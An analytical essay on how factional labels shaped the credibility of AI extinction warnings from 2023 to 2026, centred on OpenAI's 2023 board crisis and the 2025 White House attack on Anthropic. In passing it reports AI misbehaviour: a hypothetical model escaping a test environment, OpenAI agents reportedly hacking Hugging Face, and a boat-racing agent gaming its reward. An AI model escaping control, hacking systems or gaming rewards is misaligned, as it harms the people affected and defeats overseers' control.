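# How factional labels affected the credibility of AI risk warnings, 2023 to 2026

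## The movement, the labels and what credibility means

Since 2023, researchers and executives in artificial intelligence (AI) have warned that the technology could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction. Some of the warnings come from the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Opponents have often replied that the people giving the warnings belong to a movement called effective altruism, have a product to sell, or are on the political left. Such descriptions can be accurate without showing whether the danger is real. A technical risk claim, such as the claim that a model may escape human control, is about what AI systems do or could do, so only evidence about AI systems can settle it. But most people never see that evidence and have to decide how far to rely on the speaker.

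### How a charity movement came to fund AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with their money and careers. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the most effective charities. The movement's moral argument is older and comes from the philosopher Peter Singer, who asked why people feel bound to save a child drowning in front of them but not one dying in Bangladesh, when the only difference is distance. Members who accept the argument look for causes that are important, neglected and possible to make progress on. Their standard example is distributing insecticide-treated bed nets to prevent malaria.

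Some members applied the same reasoning to people distant in time as well as in space. These "longtermists" hold that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and they came to see advanced AI as one of the most likely causes of a catastrophe. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to the movement, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and the growth of the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026.

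Whether EA is now mainly an AI movement depends on which funders and years one counts. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. But Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), a criticism from the left, reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants went to long-term and existential risk, and about $150 million to global health and development. Both can be right, since Robinson was speaking of the whole movement over many years and Jacobin of one funder in one year, though that funder's balance has shifted toward long-term and existential risk.

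The movement also supplied people. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a scholarly study, describes a typical route in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, and ends up at a company that builds language models. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, by 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser that came out of EA, lists the support behind that route, including career guidance, university groups, workshops, shared offices and grants. Critics can fairly object that a hundred researchers who met the argument in the same forums and draw on the same funder do not amount to a hundred independent judgements, though these researchers may still know more about the subject than anyone else.

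It is much harder to say who counts as an effective altruist. Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep ties to the movement, and its president, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent who works at the company. Yet Scribner notes that neither she nor Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has identified as an effective altruist. The philosopher Émile Torres, a harsh critic of EA, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026). A person can also belong to the movement, work on AI safety or expect AI to cause extinction without doing the other two. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay from inside the movement, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*,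 Olvera (2026) writes that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone.

### What FTX had already done to the name

Sam Bankman-Fried was an undergraduate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when he had lunch with MacAskill in 2012. He went on to found FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, and said openly that he had entered the industry because of effective altruism, to earn a fortune and give most of it away. He became the movement's best-known success and one of its largest donors. Beck (2026) reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the Lies We Tell Ourselves* that in 2022 FTX's Future Fund, which MacAskill helped to lead, gave $160 million to organisations aligned with EA causes, including $33 million to groups connected to MacAskill.

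In November 2022 a leaked balance sheet revealed how far FTX's finances rested on Alameda Research, an investment firm that Bankman-Fried also controlled. He had moved billions of dollars out of FTX customers' accounts to pay for Alameda's investments. The exchange went bankrupt, a jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy, and he is serving 25 years. A federal appeals court upheld the conviction in June 2026. Bankman-Fried had put $500 million of the customers' money into Anthropic, an AI company.

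EA had grown steadily until then, and several difficult years followed. People still dispute how much the philosophy was to blame for the fraud. In *Stealing the Future*, the journalist David Morris argues that the movement taught Bankman-Fried that the ends justify the means. Beck, reviewing the book, considers the case unproven because Bankman-Fried also had a gambler's temperament and Elizabeth Holmes ran the Theranos fraud without any influence from effective altruism. The general public is more likely to learn the story from *The Altruists*, a Netflix series about FTX that was new in November 2026.

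One worry that does carry over to AI is that someone who thinks the stakes are high enough to excuse theft might also think they are high enough to excuse exaggeration. That is a reason to check such a person's claims about a model, though it doesn't affect how the model behaves.

### A membership that invites caricature

In the movement's own 2024 survey, 70% of respondents placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right. Men made up 68.8% of respondents and white people 75%, and the average age was 32.4. About 30% of those who named a university had attended one of the 25 highest-ranked. The survey had 2,078 respondents, and its organisers do not know how well those respondents represent the movement, because nobody has a list of its members.

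Forlini points out that a young, white, male and highly educated group is easy to portray as an elite out of touch with ordinary life. A left-leaning group is also a convenient target for a Republican administration. Some members' support for open borders gave opponents more to attack, as did the movement's odder causes. Effective altruists compare the suffering of very different creatures, and a White House memo accused them of preferring "shrimp over families". Robinson concedes that the ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misread them in good faith. Hardly any Americans could say what effective altruism was in 2024, so few knew enough to question the caricature.

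The figures are somewhat useful to a fair-minded reader, because a group with few conservatives may misjudge which policies conservatives will accept or overlook objections they would think of immediately. But the result of testing whether a model obeys a shutdown command doesn't depend on who runs the test.

### Accelerationists and present-harm researchers

Two groups with little in common opposed the extinction warnings from the start. One was the accelerationists, who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible and oppose slowing it for safety. In May 2022 a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos, whom *Forbes* later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc. *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic account in The New Atlantis, describes the name as a jab at EA. Followers of e/acc call their opponents "decels", short for decelerationists. "Doomer"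 is a similar, mostly hostile label for someone who thinks AI may well cause human extinction.

In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the founders argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture more energy, and that life, intelligence and markets are successive results of that tendency. A market with many competitors, in their view, tries many things at once and keeps what works. They think no regulator can observe or model such a complex system well enough to steer it, so regulation mostly reduces the variety that adaptation depends on. This is why they oppose what they call the "anti-AGI factions of EA" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across the board). The argument is flawed because a natural process can have bad outcomes for the people in it. A reader commenting beneath the notes pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a doctor could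 decline to treat a cancer patient because the universe favours recycling her nutrients.

E/acc was less extreme about safety research than its reputation suggests. Its founders said repeatedly that they supported work on aligning AI with human welfare. It was also not a partisan cause at first. In an informal Twitter poll, its followers split about evenly between left and right. In October 2023, Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who had shown support for e/acc, published a manifesto listing bad ideas that he blamed for a campaign "against technology and against life". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the list, which includes "existential risk", "tech ethics" and "trust and safety".

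The other group works on tech ethics and studies present harms such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Many of these researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL, which groups effective altruism with transhumanism, rationalism and four other ideologies (Mathur 2026, *P(doom)*). The same year the journal *Nature* ran an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The people who worried about extinction therefore already had critics on two sides when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023.

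Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Concern about immediate harms stayed higher than concern about extinction and did not consistently fall. One result did suggest some distraction. In the second experiment, participants who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests.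 The third and largest experiment found no such drop.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, goes through the charge premise by premise and reaches a similar verdict, because attention to present harms has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. Neither work settles the matter for institutions. People can worry about both kinds of harm at once, but legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open the question of funding and regulatory attention. The billion dollars that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 will not go to research on biased hiring software, though it might not have gone there anyway.

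By September 2026, news organisations were publishing guides to the factions. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) described "warring camps" with a cautious middle. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) described a range of competing voices and rejected the idea of two opposing sides.

### Three labels

Critics of the warnings have mostly relied on three labels, and the labels make different accusations.

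People who call a warning an EA project are alleging bad judgement. They mean that whoever gave the warning may be sincere, but has reasoned within a closed circle until an outlandish conclusion seemed obvious. The *New York Post* called the movement a "wacky cult", and Torres, whose politics are very different, calls it a dangerous cult. A record of failed predictions would support the allegation, as would signs that members repeat one another's claims without checking them.

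The commercial-motive charge is that companies warn of danger in bad faith, to make their products sound powerful, to draw attention away from other harms, or to win rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. The last of these can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules meant to protect the public come to serve the firms they govern. The charge comes from both groups of opponents. Present-harm researchers have long argued that extinction talk suits the technology companies, and The New Atlantis reports early complaints that the large laboratories were courting government for their own advantage. Evidence can also count against the charge. Giving up company shares in order to speak, for example, is a costly signal, an act that would be expensive for someone who was insincere.

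Culture-war framing treats a position as a sign of belonging to one side in American disputes over identity and values, for example by calling it "woke". No finding about AI could rebut this charge, because it accuses people of being on the wrong side and makes no claim about AI. Forlini reads the Trump administration's use of this framing as an attempt to discredit a broader anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation.

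People often combine the labels. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, speaks of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of EA-linked organisations pushing for tougher regulation, a phrase that suggests both fanaticism and self-interest. The two charges are hard to reconcile when applied to one speaker, because a fanatic believes his warnings and, unlike a cynic, will keep making them when they cost him money. A company can employ both kinds of people, but anyone who makes both charges about the same warning should explain who believed what.

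### When a speaker's motive is evidence

Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the facts and reports them honestly. The division into expertise and honesty goes back to Aristotle. The textbook chapter *Credibility* treats the two as independent, because a witness to a car crash knows what happened without any training, and an expert may have a reason to lie. The EA label mainly casts doubt on expertise, and the commercial-motive charge casts doubt on honesty. Culture-war framing works on coalition identity, the political or social camp to which an audience thinks the speaker belongs, and need not affect judgments of expertise or honesty. JoVE, a publisher of science teaching videos, adds likeability as a third component, and camp membership may affect credibility through it.

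Suppose an AI company announces that one of its models broke out of a test environment, and publishes nothing else. A reader who had thought such an escape 20% likely should ask how often the company would make this announcement if it were true, and how often if it were false. If the answers are 90% and 10%, as they might be for a company with nothing to gain, the reader's belief should rise to 69%. Now suppose the company sells protection against escaped models, and would make the announcement 60% of the time even if nothing had happened. Belief should then rise only to 27%. The reader cannot check the claim, so it is fair to take the motive into account, and it makes a large difference. Belief still doesn't fall below 20%, because a motive to exaggerate makes the announcement weaker evidence of an escape without being evidence that no escape happened.

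Then the company releases its full logs, and outside engineers with no stake in the result rerun the test. Suppose the rerun would succeed 95% of the time if the escape was real and 5% if it was not. When it succeeds, the trusting reader's confidence that the escape was real rises to 98%, and the suspicious reader's rises to 88%. The gap between them shrinks from 42 points to 10, and a second independent rerun would nearly close it. With this evidence available, the company's interest in sales has little bearing on whether the escape was real.

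(The percentages are invented; the pattern does not depend on them.)

In real cases, few readers can interpret the logs themselves, so they rely on the outside engineers, who may have ties of their own. For example, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety laboratory, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, and Coefficient Giving staff have recommended more than $70 million for the laboratory. A critic may reasonably ask for a checker from outside that network. Some warnings are also forecasts of events that no one can test by experiment, such as human extinction. An estimate of the probability of extinction depends heavily on the judgement of whoever makes it, so the speaker's record and incentives stay relevant for longer.

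Audiences do not always reason this way, and a label's effect may also change with time. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from sources they distrusted, but later tended to separate the content from its source and accepted more of it. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. It is fragile because, as *Persuasion and attitude change* explains, people must take in the arguments first, learn only afterwards that the source is suspect, and rate the source's trustworthiness straight away. An audience that hears "doomer" before the warning does not meet those conditions.

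### Belief, trust and action

Saying that a label damaged a warning's credibility can mean that fewer people believe the claim, that fewer people trust the speaker, or that officials do less about it. Each meaning requires different evidence. Hoes and Gilardi measured beliefs about AI, so their results don't show whether participants trusted Anthropic, and a poll on trust in AI companies wouldn't show how many people expect a catastrophe. Evidence of official action has to come from laws, contracts and appointments.

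Trust in the speaker, belief in the warning and willingness to act on it often change separately. A reader may think Anthropic is dishonest and its models are dangerous, and may even be surer of the danger because they distrust the company. Officials can accept that a risk exists and decline to act on it. In September 2026 Trump called the idea of AI taking over a "hoax", which denies the claim. His administration also argued that the safety outlook associated with EA would let China get ahead, and a person could accept that argument and still fully believe the warnings. When a government drops a safety rule after months of attacks on effective altruists, the decision alone does not show whether its officials stopped believing the warning, stopped trusting the people who gave it, or believed it throughout but decided that the rule did more harm than good.

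## OpenAI's board fires Sam Altman, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in November 2023 the nonprofit's board still governed the whole organisation, including the business that sold ChatGPT. The board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and its independent directors held no shares. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that year, had no seat on the board.

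OpenAI's board had six members. Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the chairman, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, all worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, a researcher at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted that Toner and McCauley had both worked in the effective altruism movement, and Toner had once worked at Open Philanthropy. Neither D'Angelo nor Sutskever had a comparable history in the movement. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted to remove Altman, so Toner and McCauley needed the votes of both Sutskever and D'Angelo.

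### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the board announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). The directors said this had hindered them in doing their job, but they gave no example and did not accuse him of neglecting safety. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and resigned. At a staff meeting after the announcement, at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing was a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

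The next morning, Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, made the first denial that safety was involved. He wrote to staff that after several conversations with the board he could say "definitively" that the decision was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices. He blamed a breakdown in communications, according to Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023). By that afternoon investors were trying to get Altman reinstated, according to running bulletins in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*.

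On Sunday the directors wrote to staff that they stood by their decision because Altman had lost their trust. Deccan Herald (2023) reported that they again cited no specific incidents. The board also replaced Murati, who had been working to bring Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. Just after midnight in California, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join Microsoft.

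Microsoft's offer gave the staff somewhere to go. On Monday, about 500 of them signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board reinstated Altman. Sutskever, who had helped to fire him, also signed, and later testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. The letter was therefore a poor measure of what the staff thought about AI risk.

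Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Shear, who had spent about 72 hours on the negotiations, called the result the path that "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved", as Fortune (2023) reported.

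### Who called it an EA coup

Slashdot's *What Exactly Happened At OpenAI?* quotes the technology reporter Kara Swisher, who wrote on the Friday night of the firing that a person "on the Sam side" had used the word "coup". Her sources described a conflict between Altman, who was pursuing profit and speed, and a nonprofit side that wanted more caution. McCauley testified in 2026 that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman telephoning employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Her account is second-hand and doesn't show that either man mentioned effective altruism.

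Swisher's report offered some evidence that safety was part of the dispute, from anonymous sources who seemed to know the company. The people who turned this into a story about effective altruism offered no inside information. On Saturday afternoon Marc Andreessen posted "E/acc!" and reposted a thread that began with Matt Parlmer, the head of General Fabrication, a Michigan company. Parlmer told "doomer people" that they had "shot [their] shot with this ridiculous stunt". The Beff Jezos account replied, "This was always their plan", and added that nobody would trust effective altruists or doomers again. David Sacks, who later became a presidential adviser, wanted founders and investors to replace the board. Lichtenberg (2023) collected these posts on Sunday in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman*, and wrote that the reason for the firing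 was still not publicly known, though several reports pointed to worries about AI's dangers.

Within 48 hours of the firing, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, posted that "if this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had just "torched $80B of value". He presented the coup as a guess at first. *Coinbase CEO to OpenAI Board* (Benjamin, 2023) describes him going on to imagine the staff following Altman to a new company, free of the "woke" nonprofit board and the "decels/EAs". By then he was treating the guess as settled. He had also applied both an EA label and a culture-war label to the four directors who fired Altman, when nobody outside the company knew why they had done it.

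Vinod Khosla, whose firm was the first venture investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in an opinion piece in The Information and ridiculed the idea that Toner's job title qualified her to judge a start-up. The subtitle included the phrase "misplaced concern about existential risk". Khosla's financial stake in OpenAI is a reason to discount his account of the board's motives, though it doesn't prove him wrong.

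The press knew little beyond the directors' biographies. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, reported Toner's and McCauley's ties to the movement, recalled that FTX's founder had also professed effective altruism, and admitted that it was hard to know how much the philosophy had contributed to the firing. He still thought it a safe bet that the episode would make the movement less popular. Within days *The Wall Street Journal* summarised the story without that doubt, writing in a standfirst that the firing "showed the influence of effective altruism" and that Altman's return "marked its limits". Jayakumar (2023) reproduces the standfirst in *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*.

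### What the people involved said later

Toner gave her fullest public explanation in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Fortune (2024) reported. She said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. According to Toner, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She said Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and had given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote an October 2023 paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to get her off the board.

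Altman said that he "very significantly" disagreed with Toner's recollection. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a sceptical essay, found most of her examples inconclusive. ChatGPT was meant to be a minor launch, and outside developers had been able to use its underlying model for about eight months. OpenAI said that the fund was in Altman's name for convenience and brought him no financial interest. The essay said that the charge about safety processes might be serious but came with no details. Newspapers had reported that Altman told directors McCauley wanted Toner removed and that McCauley called this "absolutely false", but their sources were anonymous and may have included Toner and McCauley.

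That was a fair assessment in 2024, but sworn testimony has since strengthened Toner's case. Much of it came out in OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever's stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gave him a reason to protect the company's reputation. Murati told the court that Altman would say one thing to one person "and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Nobody has seriously described Sutskever or Murati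 as an effective altruist.

Sutskever and Murati don't count as two independent witnesses, though. Sutskever said in his deposition that most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati and that he had not checked her stories with the other people in them. He now thinks second-hand knowledge should have prompted further investigation. Toner and McCauley could speak from their own experience on the board, and Shivon Zilis, a former director, supported them on ChatGPT. She testified that the "entire board" had expressed extreme concern about the launch, according to courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). But Zilis is close to Musk, whose lawyers called her as a witness.

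Toner testified that there had been "no single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley gave much the same reasons and added that senior leaders had also brought concerns to the board. Altman denied being dishonest. The jury found for OpenAI on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but Musk's case was about the company's mission and structure, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right to fire Altman.

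### How much of it was about safety

Nobody who took part in the decision has described a disagreement about how dangerous a particular model was. Shear asked about the reasons before he accepted the job, and wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" (Shear, 2023). Some readers suspected that "specific" hid a more general disagreement. Shear later told an interviewer that he saw no significant difference between Altman's and the directors' beliefs about AI's dangers or how soon they would arrive.

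The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, they found that the old board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. They attributed it to a loss of trust and concluded that the old board's public statement had described its reasons accurately. The new board issued the summary while declaring its full confidence in Altman, and the company never released the full report. Zilis testified that this troubled her more than anything else about the aftermath. The new board had reason to play down misconduct by Altman but less reason to confirm that its predecessors' statement was accurate, which makes that finding more persuasive.

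Yet the complaints about honesty repeatedly involved safety. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey, Altman gave the board an assurance in the winter of 2022 about approvals by the company's joint safety board with Microsoft, and the directors came to distrust him. At the trial, Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He contended that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely said that it didn't need one. Sutskever had raised the matter in his memo, but he conceded under questioning that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

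McCauley connected the two subjects most directly. The directors doubted that their oversight was real at a time when, she said, the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director can think every current product is safe and still decide that she can't oversee a chief executive whose reports about safety checks she doesn't believe, so WilmerHale's finding and Toner's account can both be true. If Toner is right, Lightcap's memo was too sweeping, because some of what Altman misreported was about safety practices.

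Two facts fit the EA explanation better. First, when executives warned the directors during the crisis that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not come back, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever confirmed the gist in his deposition. Second, the remaining directors talked with Anthropic that weekend about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge. OpenAI's lawyer pressed Sutskever on Toner's links to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy and Holden Karnofsky, whose wife, Daniela Amodei, was at Anthropic. Sutskever remembered Toner as the director who most supported the merger. Toner publicly disputed this, and Marketing AI Institute quotes her denying that she had arranged the call with Anthropic or that the other directors favoured a merger.

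The remark suggests that Toner would have put the mission ahead of the company, something her position required her to consider. The talks, which ended almost immediately, suggest that the directors saw Anthropic as a possible merger partner, and a critic can reasonably ask whether personal ties made it seem a better one than it was. Both came after the vote, when the directors needed a way out of a crisis they hadn't expected. Neither shows that they fired Altman to slow AI down or to benefit Anthropic.

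### Why the guess took hold

Observers that weekend did not know why the board had fired Altman, so they inferred a motive from its membership. This was a reasonable first guess, since many effective altruists worry about advanced AI and OpenAI's staff had been arguing about safety. But Toner's and McCauley's backgrounds could not confirm it, because those backgrounds would have been the same if the board had fired Altman for a reason unrelated to safety.

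The guess also fit existing concerns within OpenAI. Some executives had been uneasy about the company's EA associations, partly about Toner, since a jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried earlier that month.

The directors could have corrected the story but mostly didn't. They had prepared in secret because, as Sutskever testified, he thought that Altman would "find a way to make them disappear" if he learned of the discussions. That may explain why they gave Altman no warning, but not why they told staff so little once he was gone, although they reportedly cited legal reasons. They also misjudged how staff would react, and Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. For five days the only detailed explanations came from people who were angry about the decision. Toner's examples did not appear until six months later, long after most people had made up their minds.

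Khosla's article shows how a dispute about management became a verdict on AI risk. The reasoning was that the directors acted because they feared AI, that their action was a disaster, and that the fear was therefore misplaced. The available evidence doesn't support the first claim. Even if it did, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because people can respond very badly to a real danger.

By December, Robison (2023) was describing "doomers" and accelerationists as rival factions in Silicon Valley. Infonomena's critical *Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* said the weekend had awakened people to a "bizarre class" known variously as "safetyists", "decels", "doomers" and effective altruists, but conceded that these groups do not fully overlap and that not every director belonged to one. Lichtenberg thought such sentiment was widespread in Silicon Valley's posts that weekend.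 But the posts came from people who chose to write them, so they can't show how many others in the industry changed their minds.

### Bad judgement or a powerless board

Critics of effective altruism concluded that its members had shown poor judgement when given responsibility for an important company. They have a strong case about how the board handled the firing. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. Sutskever called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. Murati, whose complaints had supplied much of the case against Altman, wanted him back because the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

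Some of the criticism came from inside the movement. Wei Dai, commenting on *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (Salter, 2023), argued that effective altruists had tried to "play politics" with Altman. On this view, they had given him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, avoided criticising him, and then attacked him by surprise, and their mistake went back at least to Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI.

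It is hard to blame the effective altruism movement for a decision that all four directors made. D'Angelo voted the same way under the same conditions, but he kept his seat, and nobody took his vote as evidence of poor judgement among others in his line of work. The episode is some evidence about how well Toner and McCauley handle a corporate crisis, and so a reason for care before giving people like them that job again. It is much weaker evidence about the judgement of thousands of other effective altruists, most of whom, like Armstrong, had no part in the decision.

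Others concluded that a board set up to put safety first could not control a company that its investors and staff wanted to run differently. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* described a nonprofit "defanged by a conspiracy of extremely rich people" and noted that Microsoft had gained a non-voting observer's seat. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent backer of effective altruism, said that governance arrangements like OpenAI's were not enough. According to California Insider's report from the trial, Altman made a similar point on a podcast. He said the board had the legal power to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called that a governance failure of its own.

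The two conclusions are compatible, and how much weight each deserves depends on whether a better-run firing would have lasted. Murati's testimony suggests that it might have, because she shared the board's complaint but objected to its process, and an interim chief executive on the board's side would have made a considerable difference. But a careful dossier would not have stopped Nadella from offering the staff jobs, or reconciled investors to losing the company's most valuable executive. The board's weakness probably mattered more. Its power to dismiss Altman was of little use once most of the company could move to Microsoft within days, and better preparation could have reduced that threat but not removed it.

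None of this tested a technical risk claim. The allegation about GPT-4 Turbo came closest, but it concerned whether Altman had followed a review procedure and described it truthfully. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's side paid at least $300,000 as an expert witness, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Likewise, proving that Altman had lied about the review would not have shown that the model was dangerous.

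The firing bears on the claim that AI companies can be trusted to restrain themselves. Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* in May 2024 that they cannot, citing their experience at OpenAI. Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports the reply that Taylor and Summers gave for the new board. They said that the review had rejected safety concerns as the reason for the firing, and that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact. Their reply disputes what happened in 2023 but does not explain how a later board could remove a chief executive whom the staff and Microsoft wanted to keep. Campbell testified that the replacement directors lacked the safety experience of those who left, and that by the end of 2024 OpenAI was disbanding both teams that worked on long-term risks.

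## The White House accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering, October 2025

Critics have accused AI companies of warning about extinction for commercial gain for about as long as the companies have issued such warnings. In 2023 Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, according to Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*. That October the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that large companies were spreading fear of extinction to win laws that would burden open-source competitors. Opponents of SB 1047 made the same accusation in 2024. The California bill would have required safety plans from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. The accusation did not fit this bill well, because OpenAI, Google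 and Meta opposed it and Anthropic gave it only qualified support after obtaining amendments. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance made the accusation too, suggesting at a summit in Paris that AI companies that asked for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts.

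### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, gave a talk at The Curve, a Berkeley conference, and published it on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and sees that they are clothes on a chair. But when people look closely at today's AI, he said, they find "true creatures".

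Clark made several technical claims about risk alongside the imagery. He said Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model released the month before, showed a jump in signs of situational awareness, meaning the model sometimes acts as though it knows it is a tool. He said AI systems were starting to write significant parts of the software that trains their successors, though he denied that self-improving AI had arrived. He also recalled an experiment that he and Amodei had written up at OpenAI in 2016. An agent learning to score points in a boat-racing game never finished the race because it kept circling through the same high-scoring target, crashing and catching fire each time. Clark argued that language models have the same weakness because developers reward them for something that only roughly matches helpfulness.

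He made mild policy requests. He wanted the public to force AI companies to share data on jobs, monitor their products for harm to children and to mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. But he also said that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", which a suspicious reader could take as a plan to exploit alarm. He questioned other people's motives too, saying that some were "spending tremendous amounts of money" to persuade the public that AI is only a machine. He named nobody and gave no evidence, so this claim deserves as much scepticism as the accusation soon made about his own motives.

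David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He did not dispute anything Clark had said about the boat, the software or the new model. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

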